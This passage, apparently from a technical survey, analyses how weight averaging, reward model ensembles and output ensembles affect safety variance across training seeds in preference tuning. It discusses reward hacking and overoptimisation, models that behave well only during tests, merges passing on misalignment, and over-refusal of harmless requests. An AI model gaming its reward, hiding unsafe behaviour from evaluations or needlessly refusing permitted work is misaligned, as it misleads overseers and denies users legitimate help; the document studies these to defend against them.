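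*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used averaging during training instead of at the end. It studied iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers after each round, a reward model ranks them, and the next round trains on the resulting pairs. Normally the model from the previous round also becomes the new reference model, so its errors carry over. Fu and Xue instead used an average of all the earlier models as the reference.

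The experiment ran three rounds of training on Llama 3.2 3B, using helpfulness data in which 10% of the preference labels had been deliberately swapped. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. Ordinary iterative DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. With a plain average as the reference, the win rate after the third round was 63.7%, and with weights learned from the preference data it was 68.4%.

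Averaging helped much less when most of the labels were wrong. With 70% of them swapped, the third-round win rate was 46.4% when averaging with learned weights and 42.8% without averaging, so both models were worse than the starting model. All the earlier models had learned from the same bad labels, and averaging can't remove an error that every model shares. A systematic gap in the safety data would cause the same problem. Fu and Xue did not test safety and leave that to future work.

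The method in Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averages weights at three points in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. During training, a moving average of the model's own weights replaces the fixed starting model in the Kullback–Leibler penalty.
2. After several independent runs, the developer merges the resulting models into one.
3. The developer then moves the merged model part of the way back towards the starting weights.

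The procedure can be repeated, with each merged model as the next starting point. It is meant to improve the trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The second step resembles a soup of seeds and could make safety vary less between seeds in the same way, but a higher reward at a given distance from the starting model doesn't measure safety. The third step has a different effect from a soup, one that also appears in the experiments on moving averages.

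### Moving averages and the pull of the starting model

The experiments that address safety most directly use moving averages. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied why models become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. They argue that poor optimisation choices often cause this, and propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights. They report that, in tests with Llama models on three general instruction datasets, this largely avoided the loss of safety and did better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

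This claim is about the level of safety after ordinary fine-tuning, and doesn't establish whether safety varied less between seeds or whether the method works in preference tuning. Kim and colleagues also measured unsafe answers by keyword matching, a crude method that can count an apology followed by harmful instructions as a refusal.

They attribute the benefit partly to a steadier path through training and partly to keeping the original model's safety properties. The second explanation matters a great deal for preference tuning. Let θ_0 be the starting weights and θ_T the weights after T steps, and consider a model that has gone only a fraction f of the way:

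$$\theta_f = \theta_0 + f\,(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

If g_0 and g_T are the attack success rates at the start and end of training, then to first order the rate of this model is

$$g_f \approx g_0 + f\,(g_T - g_0)$$

A moving average is roughly such a model, because it lags behind the current weights. If the weights move in a straight line at constant speed and the average starts at θ_0, then

$$f \approx 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-k}}{k}, \qquad k = (1-\lambda)\,T$$

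where λ is the constant that sets how slowly the average forgets. With λ = 0.999, the average has gone only 37% of the way after 1,000 steps, 68% after 3,000 and 90% after 10,000.

This lag makes a model safer only if training makes it less safe. Kim and colleagues trained models that already refused harmful requests on data that weakened those refusals, so the lag helped. It would probably also help Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, whose non-refusal rate on jailbreaks rose from 24.8% to 38.7% over its DPO stage. The equation puts the averaged model 37% of the way through that rise, at about 30%. But if a recipe lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 10%, the same average would leave it at about 23%, losing most of the safety that training had added.

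The lag can also make a recipe look steadier than it is. If all the seeds share a starting model, moving each finished model halfway back to it roughly halves the differences between them. The spread would fall from 2.1 points to 1.05, the same as with a soup of four seeds. But the models would also lose half of what they learned in preference tuning, whereas a soup keeps what the seeds have in common. A developer who finds less variance with a moving average should therefore check how far the average has moved from the starting model.

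Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, offer a way to separate the two effects with a correction that removes the influence of old weights while keeping the smoothing. They did not design it for safety, but they report better performance and faster training than an ordinary moving average on standard language-model tests. If the corrected average lost the safety benefit that Kim and colleagues found, that would suggest the benefit came from staying near the original model. If the benefit remained, smoothing would be the better explanation.

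Averaging a tuned model too heavily with its base model can undo safety training altogether. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their base models in varying proportions. Safety scores on ToxiGen fell as the base model's share grew, levelling off near the base models' scores of about 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The WMDP result is only mildly reassuring, because refusal training mostly changes which questions a model will answer, and a knowledge test doesn't measure that.

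The paper also argues that any blend is at least as safe as the base model. The measured scores fit this claim, but it doesn't hold in general, because a blend of two models can be worse than both, as the barriers between some fine-tuned BERT models show. Being as safe as a base model that anyone can download is also a very low standard for a developer whose tuned model was much safer.

### When one ingredient is unsafe

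Averaging an unsafe model with safe ones carries a more obvious risk. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in "One bad model spoils the bunch" (2024) that common merging methods can pass on one model's misalignment along with its skills.

The earlier logistic example, in which a model complies with probability σ(z), can also show how much one model could reduce the safety of a soup. Suppose three of the four models in a soup have z = −3 on a harmful prompt, so each complies 5% of the time. The table shows the effect of varying z in the fourth model.

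| z of the fourth model | Its compliance | Mean compliance of the four | Compliance of the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 28% | 27% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | 29% | 50% |
| 13 | nearly 100% | 29% | 73% |

In the last three rows, the fourth models behave almost identically on this prompt, but the soups are very different. Testing the ingredients can't reveal how their z values differ, because compliance can't rise much above 99% even as z keeps growing. A soup usually behaves like the average of its ingredients when they are similar, but one extreme ingredient can have far more than a quarter of the influence.

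Simple tests have found that merging safe models does little damage to safety. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of aligned models almost never complied with plain harmful requests. Plain requests are an easy test, though, and refusing them is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

Merges of models with different skills also differ from soups of seeds in that each model has learned something different, so averaging weakens what each one learned, which can include refusal. *CORAM* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if N models have moved equally far from the base model in unrelated directions, their average has moved only 1/√N as far. For five models, the predicted reduction is a factor of 2.24, and the measured factors were between 2.03 and 2.09. The paper's method rescales the merged change to compensate. If only one of the five models had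 learned to refuse, a plain average would keep only a fifth of that model's weight change.

In a soup of seeds, every ingredient has had the same safety training. Each seed's change can be split into a part c that all seeds share and a part s specific to the seed. If the specific parts are unrelated and equally long, the average change Δ_S of M seeds has the squared length

$$\lVert\Delta_S\rVert^2 \approx \lVert c\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

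In Khan and colleagues' small classifier, for example, fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.44% of their overall size, and the models from two seeds ended up 0.47% apart. On these assumptions, the part of the change that seeds share makes up about 43% of its squared length. A soup of four such models would be 76% as far from the base model as each of them is, but it would keep the shared part at full strength. Refusals that every seed learned in the same way should therefore survive averaging much better than they do in a skill merge.

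If 5% of seeds produced an unsafe model, about 19% of four-seed soups would contain at least one. Testing each model before averaging would catch an obvious failure, but not a model that behaves well only during tests. Seed selection either keeps such a model unchanged or discards it, while a four-seed soup averages it with three others. Nobody seems to have tested whether its behaviour survives when it contributes only a quarter of the average.

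Developers who must merge models with different levels of safety can use more careful methods. *SafeMERGE*, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, merges only selected layers to preserve safety after fine-tuning. The survey also warns that weight arithmetic can remove a model's safety training if the weight change that made the model safe is subtracted. A soup of seeds from one recipe has no component that works against safety, so it shouldn't need these methods.

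Merged models can also fail in ways that a refusal rate does not measure. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a small set of failures in plain merges on harmful and dual-use prompts. The answers often scored below a toxicity classifier's threshold, but by the paper's own measures they had drifted away from the safety-trained model. The paper's proposed method kept answers closer to that model without copying its worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss protests at all.

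Over-refusal needs its own test for the same reason. According to *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024), existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The merges in that work combined changes with different purposes, so the result may not carry over to averaging models trained from different seeds. It is still a reason not to assume that a safer averaged model is also more useful.

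### Greedy soups and safety

A developer who has tested all the seeds may want to leave out the worst ones before averaging. The greedy soup does this by adding a seed only if it doesn't lower the averaged model's score. That rule works well when averaging itself improves the score, as it did for Wortsman and colleagues' image classifiers.

To first order, the soup's attack success rate is the mean of its ingredients' rates, so adding a second seed to the safest one makes the result worse. With four seeds and a spread of 2.1 points, the safest and second-safest differ by 1.5 points on average. Adding the second would raise the attack success rate by about 0.8 points, and the greedy rule would reject it unless curvature or favorable noise offset the increase. The procedure would then often end with a single model, as seed selection does, but after more tests.

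The Tülu 3 scores measure general performance, but they show both outcomes of a greedy soup. For the 70-billion-parameter model, no soup that Lambert and colleagues reported beat the best seed's 72.6, so a greedy soup would have kept only that seed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it would have started with the best seed, at 60.1, and added the seed that raised the score to 60.2. That 0.1-point gain is too small to show that the soup was really better.

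A more useful rule for reducing seed variance is to decide in advance how many seeds to keep. The table's figures are for five seeds with a true spread of 2.1 points, assuming perfect measurement and a soup that behaves like the mean of the models averaged into it. The last column shows the standard deviation between final models if many developers followed the same rule.

| Safest seeds averaged, out of five | Average reduction in attack success rate (points) | Spread between final models (points) |
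|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 |

Averaging the safest two seeds keeps about 70% of the benefit of seed selection and makes the final models somewhat more alike. Averaging five seeds instead of three gives up the remaining 1.2 points of improvement and only slightly narrows the spread. Dropping just the worst seed barely increases the spread and keeps an obviously failed model out of the average. The real reductions would be smaller because noisy tests sometimes pick the wrong seeds and the 2.1-point spread comes from a judge that exaggerates differences.

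The developer has to run the final audit on the averaged model itself, whichever seeds were used, because good scores for the individual models don't guarantee a good score for their average. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu soup scored 1.2 points above the mean of the two models averaged. If an averaged model's attack success rate were instead 1.2 points worse than the mean, that would cancel most of the gain from averaging the two safest seeds.

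## Reward model ensembles inside preference tuning

A model soup combines models after training, but in RLHF a developer can also intervene earlier by using an ensemble of reward models. A reward model is itself trained with a seed, which can leave it with a weakness, such as giving high scores to polished answers to disguised harmful requests. The language model can then learn to exploit that weakness. In an ensemble, any one reward model's mistake has less influence on what the language model learns.

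### How much reward models disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned each version with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between assistant replies. Within each group, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same data. Those with 3 billion parameters picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

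They agreed much less about new answers from a language model. The table shows how often two reward models ranked the same answer first out of 16. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time.

| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Assistant replies, same pretraining seed | Assistant replies, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
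| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. The fine-tuning seed, the only seed most developers can vary, mattered more in the larger reward models.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the top-scoring answer out of n, has the same winner's curse as picking the safest seed. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 summaries, it scored its pick 1.78 higher than an average summary. The gain was 1.58 (89% of that) when measured by reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and 1.35 (76%) when measured by those from other pretraining runs. The rest of the apparent gain came from the quirks of the reward model that made the pick.

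Reinforcement learning can exploit such quirks further, because it trains the language model to produce more of whatever scores well. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different reward models' scores for the language model's answers agreed less as training went on, especially when the Kullback–Leibler penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Reward model scores also vary on safety data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward outputs on the same preference data and compared their scores on four public test sets, one of them about safety. On every set, the ten scores for a typical preferred answer had a variance above 3. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied, so the outputs differed by more than a constant offset. Reward scores have no fixed unit, so we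 can't convert this variance into a difference in refusals.

### Rules for combining scores

Let R_i(x, y) be the score that reward model i gives to answer y for prompt x, and let k be the number of reward models. The three most common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i$$

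$$R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

Here λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule penalises disagreement. Suppose three reward models score two answers to a disguised harmful request. Answer A complies and is detailed and well written, and answer B refuses and explains why.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
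|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (complies) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| B (refuses) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.39 |

Two of the three models score the refusal higher, but model 1's error is large enough for the mean to favour compliance. The minimum and the variance rule favour the refusal, but with λ = 0.1 the variance rule would also favour compliance, by 1.55 to 1.40. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead. They also tried the median, which favours the refusal in this example.

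A cautious rule doesn't always make a model safer. Suppose the prompt is the harmless question about killing a computer process, A answers it, B refuses, and models 2 and 3 mark A down because of the word "kill". With the same scores, the mean would select the useful answer, but both cautious rules would select the needless refusal. These rules penalise any answer the reward models disagree about, whatever the reason, so a developer who adopts one should also test for over-refusal.

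The minimum and variance rules also require the reward models to share a zero point. Training on preference pairs doesn't provide one, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If model 1 scored every answer to this prompt 4 points lower, its preference between A and B would be the same, but the lowest scores would become 0 for A and −2.8 for B, and the minimum rule would choose the harmful answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero. The mean rule doesn't need this correction, because an offset changes both answers' means equally.

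### Cautious rules in a simulation

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences stood in for human raters. The team used its labels on answers to 46,000 prompts to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models. The seeds changed the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In one version, the team swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

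They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the small reward models and scored its answers with the large one. They were looking for overoptimisation, in which the small models' score keeps rising while the large model's score falls.

The main results use reward models with 44 million parameters. Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble raised the large model's final score by about 30% over the average single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. Those percentages depend on where the score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat the single reward model's about 58% of the time. Only the mean rule showed overoptimisation, but its win rate of 57.8% was close to the minimum rule's 58.3%.

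With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it on their own. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, and the language model then learned noticeably less.

The experiment also shows that optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs on which the reward models disagree. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores rose about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

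In the paper's appendix, the reward model with the highest validation loss didn't suffer overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Validation loss on preference pairs similar to the training data therefore wasn't a reliable way to choose a seed that was safe to optimise against.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In all of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the members shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues had 25 reward models per size, so they could compare ensembles built from five pretraining seeds with ensembles built from five fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n answer above the starting model's answer. The ensembles use the mean rule, and every member has 3 billion parameters.

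| Scoring method | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble helped, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. The rules for combining scores differed little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only with small reward models on summaries. The larger reward model's scores may be too high because it was trained on the same preference data, so a separate language model also judged the outputs. By its judgments, single reward models were again significantly worse on both tasks, but the advantage of pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds in best-of-n sampling was significant only for summaries.

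The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for assistant replies after training with 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| Weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
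| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters. With the weakest penalty in the table, training on a single reward model produced much worse replies than it did with a strong penalty. The pretraining ensemble prevented most of that decline, and the fine-tuning ensemble only some of it. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a still weaker penalty of 0.01, the differences were smaller, with scores of 2.25 for a single model, 2.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 2.65 for the pretraining ensemble.

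Both studies date from 2023 and used reward models far smaller than those in today's leading systems. They measured the average quality of answers rather than refusals, and their results don't show how much language models trained on separate ensembles would differ. An ensemble could make safety more consistent by averaging out each reward model's quirks, but these experiments support only the claim that it averages out the quirks, not that safety becomes more consistent as a result.

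### Errors that all members share

One can split a reward model's score into the true reward r, an error b that every member shares, and an error e_i from its own seed:

$$R_i = r + b + e_i$$

As in a model soup, averaging shrinks only the errors specific to each seed and leaves the shared error b unchanged. The cautious rules, which penalize variance or take the minimum score, don't correct b either. This error raises every member's score equally, so it doesn't affect the variance, and it raises the minimum by the same amount. When the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, b includes any quirk of their common pretraining run, which explains why varying the pretraining seed works better.

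Some errors remain even then. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that language models developed during reinforcement learning despite an ensemble of pretraining seeds:

- About half of the assistant's replies turned into lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original posts.
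- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The preference data already showed some of these tendencies slightly. Raters preferred somewhat longer summaries, for example, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. All the reward models extrapolated it in the same direction, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but were overconfident far from their training data.

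The equivalent in safety would be a set of reward models that all give high scores to a harmful answer because it opens with a warning, or to a refusal because it sounds careful. Every run would then learn the same mistake, so the spread between seeds could be small even though every model was unsafe or refused too much.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on cases of reward hacking, in which an answer earns a high score through features such as length or polish rather than quality. The cases included high-stakes subjects such as law and compliance, and the models failed severely in particular subcategories. The paper's remedy, which needs no retraining, finds directions in a reward model's internal activity that are associated with these features and removes them from the weights of its final layer. The experiment didn't involve ensembles, but correcting a known bias this way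 could remove part of b, which adding more seeds can't do.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take a lot of memory and computation during reinforcement learning, since each must score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead used one shared network with three output layers, or heads, each producing its own score. The paper used the minimum of the three scores to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with PPO, and averaged the results over three runs per method. When scored by a larger reward model, the results were similar to those from three separate reward models. The shared network also needed only one pass through the preference data instead of three.

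Heads on a shared network can't disagree as much as separate models can, though. Ahmed and colleagues trained the network and its heads together, while Banerjee and colleagues froze the network and trained only the heads. The usual preference loss is convex in the weights of a head on a frozen network, so with enough training all ten heads would normally converge to the same solution. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how early training stops. The disagreement may still be useful, because training is slowest to correct a head's random starting values in directions that the data rarely covers, but it can't reveal an error in the frozen network.

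Small adapters fall between the two extremes. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Each adapter changes the network's internal processing as well as its final layer, so the scores of the ensemble's members can differ in more ways.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one, so training the language model requires only one score per answer. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually have no loss barrier between them, and the method relies on this. In a summarisation experiment, a language model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

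To first order, the averaged model's score is the mean of its component models' scores, so *WARM* approximates the mean rule while running only one reward model. A single score can't show disagreement, which rules out the minimum and variance rules. Because the component models must share a pretrained model, the method also loses the variety across pretraining seeds that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The win rate again measures answer quality, not how much finished models differ in safety.

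### Ensembles for DPO

Standard DPO has no separate reward model to ensemble. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) puts the reward model back without using reinforcement learning. The method trains the language model so that the reward implied by its own probabilities matches a reward model's scores. For two answers y_1 and y_2 to the same prompt, the loss is

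$$\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big] - \beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_1) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and β and Δ_θ have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. If r̂ is the mean score of an ensemble, the language model learns from all the members at once. A more cautious version uses a set of reward models and optimises for the worst case among them.

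The scores give training a specific target for the gap between two answers' implied rewards. In the worked example, the mean scores of answers A and B differ by 0.4, and the distillation loss is lowest when their implied rewards differ by the same amount. In ordinary DPO, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067 and a gap of 10 gives a loss of 0.00005, a difference so small that different runs could end up anywhere in that range. Distillation may therefore make runs more alike on the training prompts, but it constrains responses to new kinds of jailbreak no more than ordinary DPO does.

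The same paper derives a cautious version of DPO that needs no separate reward models. Among the implied rewards that fit the preference data almost equally well, it favours moderate ones that keep the language model closer to its starting point.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead combines the implied rewards of several models tuned in the style of DPO and takes the minimum, following Coste and colleagues. Apart from a term that centres each model's rewards, the best language model for that combined reward is

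$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

where π_ℓ is the ℓ-th tuned model. An answer therefore keeps a high probability only if every model gives it one. If three models gave a harmful answer probabilities of 30%, 2% and 1%, it would enter the combination at 1%, before rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. This comes close to running several finished models together, and here the members' own tuning seeds do affect the result. It still can't remove a harmful answer that every member finds likely.

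### Penalising uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble's variance in a different way. They leave the mean score unchanged and make the Kullback–Leibler penalty stronger for answers whose scores vary more. For each answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise changes from the first expression to the second:

$$\hat R(x,y) - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

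Here R̂ is the mean score, σ² is the variance of the scores, π is the model in training and π_0 is the starting model. The language model can change its behaviour freely where the scores agree, but stays close to the starting model where they don't.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with the new penalty. Both sets of runs used the mean of the same ten heads as the reward, and a larger reward model then scored the results.

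| Measure over 80 runs | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Share of runs scoring below the starting model | 29% | 5% |

If the results follow a normal distribution, both figures for the share of bad runs imply a starting score of about 0.16. The average improvement was therefore similar under both methods, so the smaller spread didn't come from learning less on average. The comparison doesn't show whether a uniformly stronger penalty would have worked as well. The new penalty is probably stronger overall, because the heads' variances were mostly above 3 on the public test sets.

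Banerjee and colleagues also report a larger reduction in the risk of ending below the starting point, from 39% to 0.15%, in a toy problem with three options where the worst option has the most uncertain score. In six further experiments, large chatbots rated the aesthetic quality of text from Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share of bad runs fell in all six, in the best case from 36% to 7%. The paper reports all the reductions as statistically significant, but a standard test with 80 runs per method doesn't support this for the three smallest (one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%).

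The GPT-2 experiment comes close to measuring seed variance in preference tuning, although it measures a reward score rather than safety. All the runs used the same reward heads, so the spread between them came from the randomness of PPO and of the answers sampled for the evaluation, not from the reward model's seed. Penalising uncertain rewards may therefore steady the language model's own training, which simply averaging reward scores isn't designed to do.

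The method relies heavily on a safe starting model. If the starting model complies with a jailbreak and the reward models disagree about the answer, the stronger penalty preserves the compliance. Attack success could also rise even when the tuned model is unlikely to have a lower average reward than the starting model, because better answers to ordinary questions could offset the harmful ones in the average.

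### The language model's own seed

Suppose that the reward model's seed contributes variance σ_R² to the attack success rate of the finished model, and the language model's own training seed contributes σ_π². If averaging k reward models divides their part by k, the total becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{k} + \sigma_\pi^2$$

For example, if a recipe has a spread of 2.1 points and each source accounts for half of the variance, an ensemble of five reward models would reduce the spread to 1.6 points, and even a perfect reward model would reduce it only to 1.5.

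The real split could be very different. Coste and colleagues saw so little variation between PPO seeds that they used a single seed for most of their PPO comparisons. In Banerjee and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, however, the standard deviation between ordinary runs was larger than the average improvement. Both teams measured reward rather than refusals, so the split for safety can't be inferred from either result.

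A developer who trains one reward model and repeats only PPO can easily overlook the reward model's contribution to the variance, because every run inherits the same errors and the spread between runs reflects only σ_π². A soup of those runs would keep the errors too. In the example, a soup of four runs would have a spread of 1.7 points if they shared one reward model, and 1.05 points, as expected for four independent seeds, if each used its own. Each run would still be as exposed to overoptimisation as any run with a single reward model. Training all four runs on an ensemble of five would give a similar spread of 1.0 points and also protect each run against overoptimisation, but every run would need five reward model scores per answer.

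## Running several tuned models together

In an output ensemble, the developer keeps several finished models and combines their answers or probabilities whenever the system responds. This can also reduce the variance that comes from the language model's own seed, which an ensemble of reward models can't remove. The models' weights don't have to be close together, so the models can even come from separate pretraining runs.

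### Rules for combining answers

The simplest way to combine the models is to average the probabilities they give to each whole answer, which the system does by picking one model at random to answer each request. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected accuracy of such a mixture is exactly the mean of its members' accuracies. The same algebra applies to attack success. An ensemble of four independent seeds therefore halves the spread in attack success between training runs and leaves the average unchanged, which a soup does only to first order. However, an attacker who repeats a prompt will sooner or later reach the weakest model.

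Developers more often average the models' next-token probabilities at each step, which gives a different result. Suppose model A opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and then always complies, while model B opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and then refuses in half of those cases. Picking a model at random gives 47.5% compliance. Averaging gives 37.5%, because the combined model opens with "Sure" 50% of the time and then complies in 75% of those cases. The rate is lower because model B keeps half of the weight even after an opening it rarely produces. Averaging could instead give the higher compliance rate if one model tended to start with a refusal and then answer anyway.

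Other rules favour answers to which every model assigns a high probability. One takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the same as averaging their logarithms, and another takes the minimum. Chan and colleagues compared these rules on tasks such as school mathematics and database queries, mostly with two models per ensemble. Both rules were consistently more accurate than averaging the probabilities, but the tests did not measure refusals.

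A system can also combine the models' decisions. Each model writes an answer, and a classifier labels it as a refusal or not. The system can then refuse when most models refuse (a majority vote) or when at least one does (a veto). The table compares the rules for three models, assuming only two possible answers (comply or refuse) and that the models' random choices are independent.

| Prompt | Compliance of the three models | Mean | Geometric mean | Majority vote | Veto |
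|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usually refused | 5%, 27%, 73% | 35% | 27% | 23% | 1% |
| Harmful, usually answered | 73%, 73%, 95% | 80% | 84% | 91% | 51% |
| Harmless | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 90% | 97% | 73% |

A majority vote strengthens whatever most of the models do, so it raises compliance with the second harmful prompt. The veto always lowers compliance, including with harmless requests. Both methods depend on the classifier that detects refusals. If it missed refusals as often as WildGuard misses them on jailbreaks, many vetoes would not take effect.

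### The geometric mean of DPO models

Averaging log-probabilities has a special justification for models tuned with DPO. Let π_1, …, π_M be models tuned from the same reference model π_ref with the same β. Each one is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward:

$$r_m(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_m(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_m(x)$$

where Z_m(x) depends only on the prompt. The best policy for the mean of these rewards, r̄, is proportional to π_ref exp(r̄/β). Substituting the rewards gives

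$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\pi_m(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/M} = \;\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(y\mid x)^{1/M}$$

The Z_m terms disappear because they multiply the probability of every answer to a prompt by the same factor. The M copies of π_ref to the power 1/M cancel the π_ref in front. The best policy for the mean reward is therefore the geometric mean of the models, rescaled so its probabilities add up to one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves the same result for unequally weighted rewards. A soup approximates this policy with a single model, because averaging the models' weights also averages their log-probabilities to first order.

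The identity is exact for whole answers, but a system that applies it token by token has to rescale the probabilities after every token. The scaling factor depends on the text so far, so the factors don't cancel. The rescaling is largest where the models disagree about the next token, which partly removes the intended penalty for disagreement. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which derives the identity from implicit rewards, also treats the token-level version as an approximation.

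The token-level product can be a poor approximation of the whole-answer product. Chan and colleagues combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find names that fit both. The token-level product gave too much weight to vague endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same endings with a prompt that asked for someone who was both. The log-probabilities from this prompt had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the whole-answer product but only 0.09 with those of the token-level product. As a remedy, they used sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several partial answers in parallel, weights each by how well the models agree on it, and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones.

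Even the exact version could raise over-refusal, because the geometric mean favours wording that the models share, and refusals may vary less in wording than helpful answers do. Suppose that two models each refuse a harmless request 10% of the time, using the same sentence, and spread the other 90% evenly over 100 helpful answers, 50 of which are common to both models. The geometric mean gives zero probability to any answer that only one model produces, so after rescaling, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 18%.

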